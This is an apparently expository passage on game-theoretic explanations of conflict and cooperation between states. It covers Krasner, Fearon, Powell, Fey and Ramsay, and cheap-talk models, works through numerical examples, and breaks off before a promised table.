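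Those who blame interests can explain why honest people keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. A party that minds breaking a promise has different payoffs, and if it minds enough, it is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty has the same effect. Suppose it reduces the payoff of anyone who cheats by 0.7. Cheating a compliant partner then yields 0.8, less than the 1 from mutual compliance, but complying alone still yields −1, worse than the −0.7 from mutual cheating. The parties are now in an assurance game, where it makes sense to discuss their intentions. Those who blame interests would therefore negotiate over penalties and inspections before they worried about trust.

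Repetition can act as a penalty too. If A and B expect to meet again, each can threaten to stop complying permanently if the other cheats. Cheating then brings 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, while complying brings 1 in every round. With these payoffs, mutual compliance can last if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But if both know which round will be the last, each will cheat in that round because no punishment can follow. Neither then has a reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

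Liberals in international relations, who are more hopeful about cooperation than realists, often rely on repeated games. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives an example in which each player loses 15 over three rounds of joint defection but only 3 over three rounds of cooperation, so cooperation can be worth a great deal over time. However, the post notes that liberals cannot use so simple a game to dismiss the realist worry about relative gains. A state that falls far enough behind in the first round may reasonably doubt that it will survive to play the third.

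### Agreeing that there should be a rule, and fighting over which

In the standards game, neither side wants to cheat. A prefers audits and B prefers self-testing, but each would rather accept the other's rule than have no common rule. Both common rules lie on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse.

The political scientist Stephen Krasner thought that much international politics takes place on this frontier. His article *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), subtitled "Life on the Pareto Frontier", examines the rules for broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing other countries from satellites). States disagreed about which of several outcomes to choose, rather than failing to find one that would be better for everyone, and relative power decided the choice. In broadcasting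 and remote sensing, where power was unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, they set up no common regime. They did create regimes for the radio spectrum and telecommunications, where no state could settle the distribution alone. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so even a strong state needs others to stay off its channels.

Krasner describes three ways of using power in such disputes, and each has a counterpart in the standards game. A strong party can decide who takes part, for example by agreeing on audits with its friends before B is invited. It can also move first. If A adopts audits and cannot go back, B gets 1 by following and 0 by refusing, so it will follow. Finally, a strong party can change the payoffs. If A closes its market to firms that test themselves, and this lowers B's payoff from self-testing by 1.5, to 0.5, B will prefer audits. Each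 of these can leave B with the rule it likes less, even if B isn't mistaken about anything.

The standards game has a third equilibrium, in which each party insists on its own rule two times in three. They then settle on a common rule in only four cases out of nine, and each gets an average of two thirds, less than the 1 it would get by agreeing to the other's rule. Talking can help somewhat, because the parties could agree to toss a coin and get 1.5 each on average. But a party that expects to win by moving first has no reason to accept the coin toss.

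Scholars in the 1980s generally thought that choosing a telecommunications standard was easier than escaping a prisoner's dilemma. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, James Fearon (1998) argues that most cooperation requires the parties both to agree on terms and to enforce them. A long future makes enforcement easier, because there is more time to punish cheating, but it also gives the parties more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose A would get 2 a year from a standard with audits, 1 a year from a standard without them, and nothing until it and B agree. If the standard will last two years, A gains by holding out for audits only if B gives in within one year. If it will last ten years, A gains even if B takes almost five years to give in. Fearon suggests that such bargaining may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the usual theories of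 cooperation do.

The evidence on who wins gives less support to the view that strong states get their way. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, start from the same coordination game but look at how well a country's standards bodies fit the international ones. They argue that this fit, which is largely accidental, decides whose firms move first when a standard becomes global. Their later project covered three private bodies: the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which together produce 85 per cent of international product standards, and the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules more than a hundred countries use.

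Büthe and Mattli (2011) surveyed over two thousand firms and conducted more than two hundred interviews for *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*. They found that American interests tended to win in accounting and European interests in product standards. The economic power of states does not easily explain this split, because one would expect it to favor the same side in both areas. Büthe and Mattli attribute the wins to learning about the agenda early and presenting a unified position. American institutions made this possible in finance but not in manufacturing, and European institutions did the reverse.

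Information therefore matters more than Krasner's account would suggest, but the information that matters is mostly about what a committee will discuss and when. Learning what European firms really wanted would have helped American manufacturers little once the committee had written its draft. Büthe and Mattli also found that states played little part in the process. This may not hold everywhere, since *The Politics of International Standardization*, a more recent set of studies, finds that political and strategic motives, as well as economic ones, drive work at the International Organization for Standardization.

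### Misunderstanding between unequal parties

Peace researchers raised a different objection to the hope of ending conflicts through better communication when one side has far more power. For example, a landowner who takes half of his tenants' harvest as rent might learn at a workshop that they are not plotting to burn down his house, and they might learn that he is not cruel. Both sides would be less angry, but the rent would stay the same. The tenants might even be worse off, because their anger was the main thing that might have persuaded him to lower it.

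Herman Schmid argued in *Peace Research and Politics* (1968) that peace researchers who try to control conflicts end up serving those who already run the system. For Schmid, incompatible interests are part of how a society is organised, whether or not its people are quarrelling. A researcher who took the weaker side seriously might have to make a hidden conflict more open, whereas Burton's panels tried to calm a visible one. Schmid was criticising peace research in general, including Galtung's, but his criticism applies especially to Burton's method, because a panel that refuses to say who is right treats a landowner and his tenants alike.

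A year later, *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (Galtung, 1969) proposed the idea of *structural violence*, in which people suffer avoidable harm because of unequal power, even though nobody in particular attacks them. Galtung writes that one husband who beats his wife commits personal violence, while a million husbands who keep a million wives in ignorance are a case of structural violence. Starvation also counts as violence when the world could feed those who starve. By this standard, a quiet and friendly dispute can still involve structural violence.

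Although both men give weight to structure, Galtung rejected Schmid's critique and his proposals, and thought Schmid had misrepresented him. He also warned that researchers who attended only to structural violence would overlook people being shot. But his definition of violence covers every avoidable gap between how people live and how they could live, which makes it hard to name a society without violence and again leaves an outside analyst to decide what people could have had.

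Burton would not have seen himself as defending the powerful. In *Conflict as a Function of Change* (1966), he criticised both the balance of power and collective security as systems for preserving existing power relations, in which change could come only through force or threats. He also questioned the belief underlying both systems, that states' vital interests objectively conflict. If he was right, the strong could give way without losing anything they needed, which may be true in some disputes between states. But the landowner needs the rent to live as he does, and he can leave the workshop if the talk turns to it. The objection seems strongest where only one side can live with the present arrangement indefinitely.

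*Paradigms in conflict* (A. J. R. Groom, 1988) contrasts peace researchers with strategists, who think in terms of power politics and threats and whose approach decision-makers adopt most often. Surprisingly, strategists agree with peace researchers like Schmid, against Burton, that the clash of interests is real. But strategists usually want to manage it on behalf of a government, while Schmid wanted to help whoever was losing.

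### Talks that are not meant to succeed

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, pointed out in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) that governments also negotiate for what he called side effects, which have little to do with reaching an agreement. They may want to stay in contact, learn about the other side's plans, deceive it, make propaganda, or impress a third country. Talks may also take the place of violent action for a while. Some of these purposes are harmless, and staying in contact can be useful to both sides, but others give a government reason to keep attending talks while preventing an agreement.

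The safety-testing example shows how one side can benefit from delay. Suppose A complies as a gesture of goodwill while talks continue, and B, with *g* at 1.5, secretly cuts corners. In each round of talks, B gets 1.5 and A loses 1. B would get only 1 under an agreement it had to keep, so it will raise new questions, ask for another meeting, and praise the constructive atmosphere. If A knew B's payoffs, it would stop complying until B signed, but otherwise B's requests for more time may look much like those of an honest party with a slow bureaucracy.

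A government can use negotiations as propaganda without deceiving its opponent. New Paradigms Forum notes that talks can show a government's own public, or other countries, that it wants peace even if its opponent does not, and that it has "gone the extra mile" before turning to other means. Both negotiators may know that the talks are meant for another audience, in which case they do not need a mediator to help them understand each other. But negotiations can also fail when both parties sincerely want an agreement.

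### How much is really zero-sum

The main reply to this view is that very few disputes are purely *zero-sum*, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), treating pure conflict as a special case. According to the textbook chapter *Interactions*, political dealings usually involve both cooperation, which can make everyone better off, and bargaining, which divides what there is.

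The examples in this dispute support this. In the prisoner's dilemma with *g* at 1.5, the two parties get a combined total of 2 if both comply, 0.5 if one cheats and 0 if both cheat. In the standards game, they get a combined total of 3 from either common rule and nothing without one. Even a landowner and his tenants share an interest in bringing in the harvest. Competition for rank is closest to zero-sum, because two states cannot both be first, but a state may accept second place if it gets enough trade or security in return.

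Two governments that want the same province would also both lose soldiers and money in a war over it, so there is usually some division of the province, or some payment for it, that both would prefer to fighting. A realist can answer that such a deal may strengthen one side, which could then demand more next year. Where that is not a danger, incompatible interests explain why the two governments make rival claims, but not why they would fight over them when both could do better by settling.

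## The view that conflicting interests keep misperceptions alive

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, tries to explain why governments fight when a settlement would leave both better off. He finds it misleading to separate wars that leaders wanted from wars they blundered into, as historians often do, because even a war that both sides wanted leaves them worse off than if they had agreed to the same result without fighting. A mistake is not enough to explain a war either, since governments that know they may be mistaken could ask each other. Something must have kept them from asking or from believing the answer, and in many cases it was their conflicting interests.

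### The bargaining range

Let A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them, and let *x* be the share that A gets. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. Fighting is then worth *p* − c_A to A on average and 1 − *p* − c_B to B. A prefers a peaceful share *x* to war if *x* is above *p* − c_A. B keeps 1 − *x*, so it prefers the same division to war if *x* is below *p* + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer to war any division between

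*p* − c_A and *p* + c_B.

This interval is the *bargaining range*. Its width is c_A + c_B, the combined cost of the war, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon illustrates it with two people dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

The result needs three assumptions. The two sides must know that *p* has one true value, even if they disagree about what it is. They must not enjoy gambling, meaning that they like half the territory at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. (Fearon thinks Hitler may have been an exception.) And they must be able to divide what they are fighting over, or make up for an uneven division with money or concessions on other issues.

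Fearon is also sceptical of spirals between peaceful states. He finds it far-fetched that two governments in a pure assurance game would fail to agree to cooperate if coordination were their only problem. If a government arms without expecting the war that follows, it has miscalculated, and he asks why diplomacy did not correct the mistake.

### Why they do not simply tell each other

In a simple example, *p* is 0.6 and war would cost A 0.1. Both sides know these numbers, but only B knows its own cost. With probability 0.4 B is resolved, and war would cost it 0.05. With probability 0.6 it is irresolute, and war would cost it 0.3. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. A resolved B accepts any demand up to 0.65, and an irresolute B accepts any demand up to 0.9.

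| A's demand | If B is resolved (40%) | If B is irresolute (60%) | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.65** | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | B accepts, A gets 0.65 | 0.65 |
| **0.9** | B fights, A gets 0.5 | B accepts, A gets 0.9 | 0.74 |

A does better by demanding 0.9, which leads to war with probability 0.4. If war comes, A gets 0.5 and B gets 0.35, less than the 0.6 and 0.4 they would have got from a division at 0.6. A has judged the odds correctly and takes the risk on purpose, as it would whenever it put the chance of a resolved B below 62.5 per cent.

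Letting B speak first does not help. If A believed B's claim to be resolved, it would demand only 0.65. An irresolute B would then keep 0.35 by making the claim but only 0.1 by admitting the truth, so it would make the claim too. A knows this, so it ignores what B says and demands 0.9. Fearon proves more generally that in this kind of bargaining, unless A picks its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. Cheap talk can be more effective in some other settings, where the speaker has less to gain from lying.

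The war in this example is subjective by the full-information test, because A would have demanded 0.65 if it had known that B was resolved. The quarrel over shares is objective, and it keeps A from learning whether B is resolved. Even a device that revealed B's true cost would be hard to get B to accept, because it would raise A's average from 0.74 to 0.80 but leave B with what it gets now, 0.35 if it is resolved and 0.1 if it is not.

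Fearon sees the same problem in July 1914. On 18 July Jagow, the German foreign secretary, wrote to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Russia would have given the same warning if it had meant to back down, and it did little to change minds in Berlin.

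The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also had something to hide. If he had revealed how firmly Germany stood behind Austria, Germany would have looked like the aggressor to the British public and to Social Democrats at home. So he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with its proposals for a mediating conference. As a result, Grey, the British foreign secretary, may not have seen that he needed to give a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer easily back down.

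Sometimes a government hides its strength instead of exaggerating it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved. Most historians of the war think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have been less likely to win.

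A party that cannot persuade with words can send costly signals, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. The danger that these signals will start a war often keeps an irresolute party from sending them. If B is resolved, it may therefore have to run a real risk of war to show it. Governments may even fight over something minor so that others will think they are tough, which is one explanation of the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam.

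The example depends partly on A's right to make a final demand. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), looked for results that hold under every bargaining procedure in which either side can always choose war. If the parties are uncertain only about each other's costs, some procedures avoid war altogether. In the example, a rule that always gives A 0.6 would avoid war. Both types of B prefer 0.4 to fighting, A prefers 0.6 to the 0.5 it expects from war, and nobody has a reason to lie because the division does not depend on what anyone says. But A expects 0.74 from its risky demand, so it has no reason to agree to such a rule.

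Uncertainty about strength is worse. Fey and Ramsay show that if the losses from war are small enough, no procedure rules it out. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.4 if B is strong and 0.8 if B is weak, both are equally likely, and each side would lose 0.05 of the value at stake by fighting. A weak B can always claim to be strong, so a peaceful procedure has to give both types the same terms. But a strong B will not let A have more than 0.45, and A expects 0.55 from fighting. If each side would lose 0.1 or more, one division would satisfy A and both types of B.

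### When both sides expect to win

In 1904 the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to more than one. The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought wars usually begin with a disagreement of this kind, which later writers call *mutual optimism*. If both people in the $100 example were certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 could satisfy both.

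Blainey blamed such disagreements on moods that shut out reality. Fearon asked whether rational leaders could also disagree in this way. On the usual strict definition, rational people with the same information reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only if each knows something the other does not. But then each leader should also doubt their own estimate. An enemy's willingness to fight should make them less confident, because the enemy may know something they do not.

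Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, turned this thought into a proof that mutual optimism never causes rational states to fight. They assume that both sides know war is wasteful, that war happens only if both prefer it to a settlement, and that both can see it coming. To illustrate the logic, imagine two generals who each know only their own army's strength, a number from 1 to 10. If they fight, the stronger army wins, and equal armies have even chances. Battle is costly, and the alternative is an equal split.

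A general with a 6 would beat a randomly chosen opponent 55 per cent of the time, so he may be tempted to fight. But generals with a 5 or less expect to lose and will decline. Against those who are still willing, a 6 nearly always loses, so he declines as well. The same reasoning then applies to a 7, an 8 and a 9. A general with a 10 could fight only another 10, with even odds and some harm from fighting, so he declines too and nobody fights.

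In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) defend the traditional view. They reply that Fey and Ramsay leave out how beliefs lead to war. Existing models, they argue, supply two routes, costly signalling and the trade-off between demanding more and risking a fight, which A faced in the worked example. In *Online Appendix for "Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War"*, Slantchev and Tarar (2010) trace the peaceful result to the assumptions that either side can impose peace alone, as each general can by declining, and that the parties' behaviour does not affect their payoffs. A real general with a 9 does not need the other's consent to attack, and he can also demand four fifths of the territory and see how the other responds.

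In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) study models in which either side can start a war. They accept that war occurs in these models but deny that mutual optimism explains it, because each can occur without the other. The worked example shows war without mutual optimism, since A and B agree that A's chance of winning is 0.6 and may still fight. Mutual optimism can also occur without war. If A thinks its chance is 0.6, B thinks its own is 0.5, and war would cost each of them 0.1, they are too optimistic between them. But A will settle for 0.5 and B for 0.4, so they can still make a deal. In a later paper, Fey and Ramsay find that wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic.

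Both camps therefore accept that private information can lead rational states into war, and they disagree mainly about how much of the blame belongs to optimism. The answer matters to a mediator because, if optimism were the usual cause, a shared military estimate might often keep the peace. In the worked example, A and B already share such an estimate, but A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, which B has good reason to exaggerate or hide.

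### Deals that nobody can promise to keep

Sometimes two sides cannot settle even though neither has a secret. In a *commitment problem*, a settlement that both would accept fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. For example, A and B dispute a territory that yields 1 a year for two years. A's chance of winning a war is 0.3 this year and will be 0.9 next year, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. If B attacks now, it has a 70 per cent chance of holding the territory for both years, so its expected payoff is 1.35. If B waits, A can give it everything this year, worth 1. But A could get 0.85 by fighting next year, so it cannot credibly promise B more than 0.15 then. Waiting brings B at most 1.15, so B attacks.

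Both would have done better if B had received 70 per cent in each year. That split is worth 1.4 to B and 0.6 to A, compared with 1.35 and 0.55 from war. B turns it down because both sides know that A would demand more next year. Fearon stresses that B does not have to fear an attack to choose war, since the peace it would have to accept later is bad enough. B does not have to think badly of A either, because any government in A's position would be tempted to demand more. So a frank conversation would only confirm B's reasons for attacking.

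German leaders in 1914 worried in this way about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. He claims only that this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism behind several apparently different kinds of war. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the two-year example, what A can get by fighting rises from 0.55 to 0.85, a shift of 0.3, while peace would save only 0.1.

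An advantage from striking first can also have this effect, because a state that keeps talking gives the other side the chance to strike first. In the worked example with a resolved B, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. A will then hold back only for a share of at least 0.6, and B only if A gets 0.55 or less, so no division will keep both from attacking. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks such advantages are more likely to narrow the bargaining range and so make other problems harder to solve.

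Territory can also shift power when it changes hands. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Perhaps he wanted only the islands, but he had no way to commit himself to stopping there.

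Powell also uses commitment problems to explain wars that continue, or begin, after the uncertainty has mostly gone. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, although each side usually learns what the other can do within a few years of fighting. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure of his aims. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became surer of his aims and less willing to concede. A few days before the war, Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote to Chamberlain that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Powell allows that German doubts about British resolve also fit the events of 1939, but on the British side, at least, better information made war more likely.

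The theory is less clear about how such wars end. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing versions do not explain how fighting would solve the problem unless one side destroys the other. Governments have sometimes prevented the problem by changing the situation that causes it. In classical balance-of-power politics, for example, a state that gained territory was expected to let other states make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to attack it before it grew too strong.

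### Things that the parties cannot divide

Some disputes seem to offer no middle ground. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and Burton's hope that parties would revise their aims looked weakest for a valley that both sides hold sacred. If only a few outcomes are possible, none may fall within the bargaining range. Fearon accepts this logic but thinks it rarely applies, because governments can add money or concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley considered buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with building contracts. Where such arrangements are unthinkable, as they were when a quarrel over the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian war, Fearon mostly blames domestic politics and convention.

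Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose A and a resolved B have the same costs as in the worked example but cannot divide their territory. War would give A 0.5 on average and B 0.35. A lottery that gave A the whole territory with probability 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so both should prefer it to war. But after the lottery, the loser has nothing and can still expect to gain by fighting, 0.5 if it is A and 0.35 if it is B. Even if they understood each other perfectly, they would still need a way to hold the loser to the result.

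### When inspection is itself dangerous

Peace can also be expensive if it requires both sides to stay armed. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower feared that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An agreement to arm less would save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states so rarely make one.

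Coe and Vaynman think that each side's fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting inspectors look wherever they like. They show that if inspection had no other effect, the two sides could always find a workable deal, even if cheating was very tempting. But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see how well a base is defended and where its weak points are. Inspection therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or build up its own arms.

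A made-up case shows how these requirements can clash. B gains 0.15 by arming undetected and loses 0.35 if A catches it, so deterring B takes at least a 30 per cent chance of detection. The deal is worth 0.6 to A. Attacking would be worth 0.5 if A learned nothing from inspections, but inspectors also learn things of military use, so each percentage point of detection adds 0.004 to that value. Above 25 per cent, A would rather attack than keep the deal, so no level of inspection meets both requirements. If inspectors learned half as much of military use, any chance of detection from 30 to 50 per cent would meet both.

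A party that keeps the rules may still refuse inspection because it fears what the other side would do with the information. This complicates the earlier idea that an honest party can prove itself by opening its test sites. According to Coe and Vaynman, such a refusal occurred in Iraq after 1990. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programmes and guarded his life. The United States was trying to get him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

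This was a serious misperception, and a real conflict over who should rule Iraq kept it alive. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war of 2003 would not have happened without the trade-off. That seems too confident, since it assumes that the United States mainly wanted to end the weapons programmes and would have left Saddam in power once it was sure they had ended.

In their other cases, agreements succeeded where the trade-off was mild or absent. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which take years to build and are easy for spies to count. They did not limit armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" and shown France that the British guarantee against a German attack was worth little.

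In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. One device could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. But *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, a Perry World House article, points out that verification becomes important only once both sides are open to a deal. Vaynman's later book argues that political upheaval at home can make such deals possible, according to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

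### Whether leaders learn as the models assume

Psychologists of foreign policy can object that real leaders do not reason as these models assume. A rational leader who meets unexpected firmness should wonder whether the enemy is stronger than she thought. The officials Jervis describes, who see too much hostility in others and overlook how their own actions appear, would probably conclude that the enemy is stubborn. On this view, Jagow may have dismissed the Russian warnings because he did not want to believe them, rather than because he was sensibly allowing for bluffing.

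Fearon himself offers some evidence for the objection. If leaders used private information about military strength as his theory supposes, the archives should contain cases of them lowering their estimate of their own chances when an opponent stood firm. He knew of no clear case in any international crisis, although he found that leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that disagreements about relative strength may come more from the difficulty of judging a complicated war than from secrets. This weakens his reading of 1904, which concerns strength, more than his reading of 1914, which concerns resolve.

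He still defends starting with rational leaders, because we can measure the damage done by bias only if we know what unbiased leaders would have done. In the worked example, A demands 0.9 whenever it puts the chance of a resolved B below 62.5 per cent. If the true chance is 40 per cent and an overconfident A puts it at 10 per cent, correcting the error would change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. But if the true chance is 70 per cent and A puts it at 40 per cent, the error causes all the wars, because A would demand only 0.65 if it knew the true chance.

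## When words that cost nothing can be believed

The three views first disagree about whether to believe a statement that has nothing to back it. If conflict comes mainly from misperception, a frightened government may only need to explain that it means no harm. Those who blame incompatible interests reply that a government planning an attack would say the same. On the third view, how much a listener can learn depends on how much the speaker would gain by lying. In Fearon's bargaining model, the temptation to lie is so strong that the listener learns nothing. Economists have worked out what such unbacked statements, which they call "cheap talk", can achieve when the temptation is weaker.

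### Why honest statements may be vague

Suppose a government faces a threat that only it can measure, and asks an ally for aid. The right amount is a number between 0 and 1, and the ally initially considers every number equally likely. The ally wants to send the right amount, while the government wants slightly more, by an amount *b* that both know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the aid sent and the amount it wants. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied problems like this, in which one party has the information and the other makes the decision.

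Let *b* be 0.05. If the ally believed every figure it heard, a government that needed 0.30 would ask for 0.35. The ally would learn to subtract 0.05, and the government would then ask for 0.40. So the ally can't trust exact figures or correct them. Crawford and Sobel showed that the government can still convey the broad range its need falls in.

With *b* at 1/20, there can be three categories, low, medium and high. Low runs from 0 to 2/15, medium from 2/15 to 7/15, and high from 7/15 to 1. The ally responds to each word with the midpoint of its category, which is about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A government that needs 0.40 would like to get 0.45. It can get 0.30 by telling the truth or 0.73 by exaggerating, and 0.30 is closer to 0.45. *Cheap Talk*, a survey by Farrell and Rabin (1996), explains that when the listener believes only a few different things, the available exaggerations may be too large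 to be tempting.

The boundaries have to fall where the government is indifferent between two neighbouring words. If it needs exactly 2/15, it wants about 0.18, which is halfway between 0.07 and 0.30. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) gives the general formula, in which category *i* out of *n* ends at *i*/*n* + 2*bi*(*i* − *n*). Each category is 4*b* longer than the one below it, so the word "high" is the vaguest, because the government is tempted to exaggerate upwards. The lowest category has a length above zero only if

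2*n*(*n* − 1)*b* < 1.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives the resulting limits. Two categories are possible only if *b* is below 1/4, three if it is below 1/12, and four if it is below 1/24. At 1/4 the lower of two categories has zero width, so the government conveys no information and the ally sends 0.5 whatever it hears.

Three rough categories still reduce the ally's average squared error by about four fifths, from 0.083 to 0.016. A diplomat who will say only that her government takes a matter very seriously may therefore be as informative as her position allows, and if pressed for a figure, she would give one that nobody could believe.

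This works because a government in greater need wants more aid than one in less need, and neither wants an unlimited amount. In Fearon's model, by contrast, both types of B want A to demand as little as possible, so both prefer to send the same message. Even where talk could be informative, the ally might ignore everything it hears. The government would then have no reason to choose its words carefully, and the ally would be right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd to expect one between people who share a language and have no reason to lie, but logic alone doesn't rule it out.

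### A promise that everyone would make

The assurance game looks like the ideal case for cheap talk. Both parties act, and they talk about what they intend to do. Suppose A promises to comply with the safety-testing standard. If B believes the promise and complies, A gets 1 by complying too and 0.5 by cutting corners, so A has good reason to keep its promise.

Robert Aumann, an Israeli-American game theorist, argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that B learns nothing from A's promise to comply. Suppose A doubts B and has decided to cut corners. A gets 0.5 if B complies and 0 if B does not, so A still wants B to comply and will make the same promise it would make if it planned to comply itself. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

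The objection holds only if *g*, the payoff from cutting corners against a partner that complies, is above 0. If *g* were 0, a party that planned to cut corners would not care what the other did and would have no reason to mislead it. Most security disputes are probably closer to Aumann's case, since a state that arms gains something if its neighbour does not.

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties that a credible statement might have. A statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise to comply in the assurance game is self-committing but not self-signalling, and in the prisoner's dilemma it is neither. Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's argument seriously, but suspect that talk would still do much to help the two parties cooperate.

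Farrell had earlier suggested that whether a promise can be believed depends on whether the speaker has already decided what to do. If A has already decided to cut corners, its promise proves nothing. But if A has not yet decided, making the promise may lead it to expect that B will comply, and A then does best to comply too. B can work this out, so it has some reason to believe A. Charness found in the laboratory that promises worked much better when people made them before choosing what to do. If governments behave similarly, talks should help more before a government commits to a secret programme than afterwards.

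This reply assumes that B knows A has assurance payoffs. A party with prisoner's-dilemma payoffs would make the same promise and then break it. Talk can therefore help two willing parties coordinate their expectations, but it can't by itself show that they are willing.

In the standards game, the difficulty arises when both sides speak at once. "I am adopting audits" is self-committing, and it is also self-signalling because A wants B to believe it only if it is true. If only A speaks, the two will probably agree on audits. But if B announces self-testing at the same moment, neither has reason to follow the other, and they have to try again. Farrell and Rabin cite a proof by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, each side can expect at least what it would get under the other's preferred rule. At worst, a party gives up and lets the other choose, which gives it 1 here, compared with two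 thirds when both randomise without talking.

### How talk can stop an arms race

The hardest case for cheap talk is when a few aggressive leaders can set off fear that spreads to the others. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models this case as a choice between building new weapons and refraining. As before, leaders differ in their private cost of arming, gain a little if they alone arm, and lose a large amount *d* if only the other side arms. Leaders whose cost is below the gain are *committed racers*, who arm whatever they expect the other side to do.

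Baliga and Sjöström show that everybody arms if, for every possible cost *c*,

*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c*,

where *F*(*c*) is the share of leaders whose cost is *c* or less. To see why, suppose that everyone with a cost below *c* arms. A leader with a cost of *c* then loses *F*(*c*) × *d* on average by refraining, and if that is at least as much as *c*, the small extra gain from arming against a peaceful opponent tips the balance. This is true at every level, so the fear never stops spreading. In the earlier example, with costs spread evenly from 0 to 90 and a loss of 100, *F*(*c*) × *d* is 1.11*c*, so the condition holds. It holds however few committed racers there are. If the gain is 0.9, only one leader in a hundred is a committed racer, but all of them still arm.

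Now let the two leaders each say "hawk" or "dove" at the same time before they choose. Aggressive leaders would rather say "dove", as peaceful ones would, because saying "hawk" would warn the other side to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if peaceful leaders said "dove" and aggressive ones said "hawk", both sides would still arm with certainty.

Their solution is to have only the leaders in between say "hawk". With one committed racer in a hundred, the equations in their paper give the following groups:

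| Cost of arming | Share of leaders | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17 | 19% | Dove | Arms whatever the other says |
| 17 to 21 | 4% | Hawk | Refrains only if the other also says "hawk" |
| Above 21 | 77% | Dove | Refrains only if the other also says "dove" |

Two leaders who both say "hawk" stay at peace. Committed racers never say "hawk", so each leader has learned that the other is willing to refrain from arming if it can be sure of the same in return. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", the peaceful leaders refrain and the dishonest ones arm.

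No leader gains by leaving their group. The next table shows three leaders' average payoffs from each course of action, with the best in bold.
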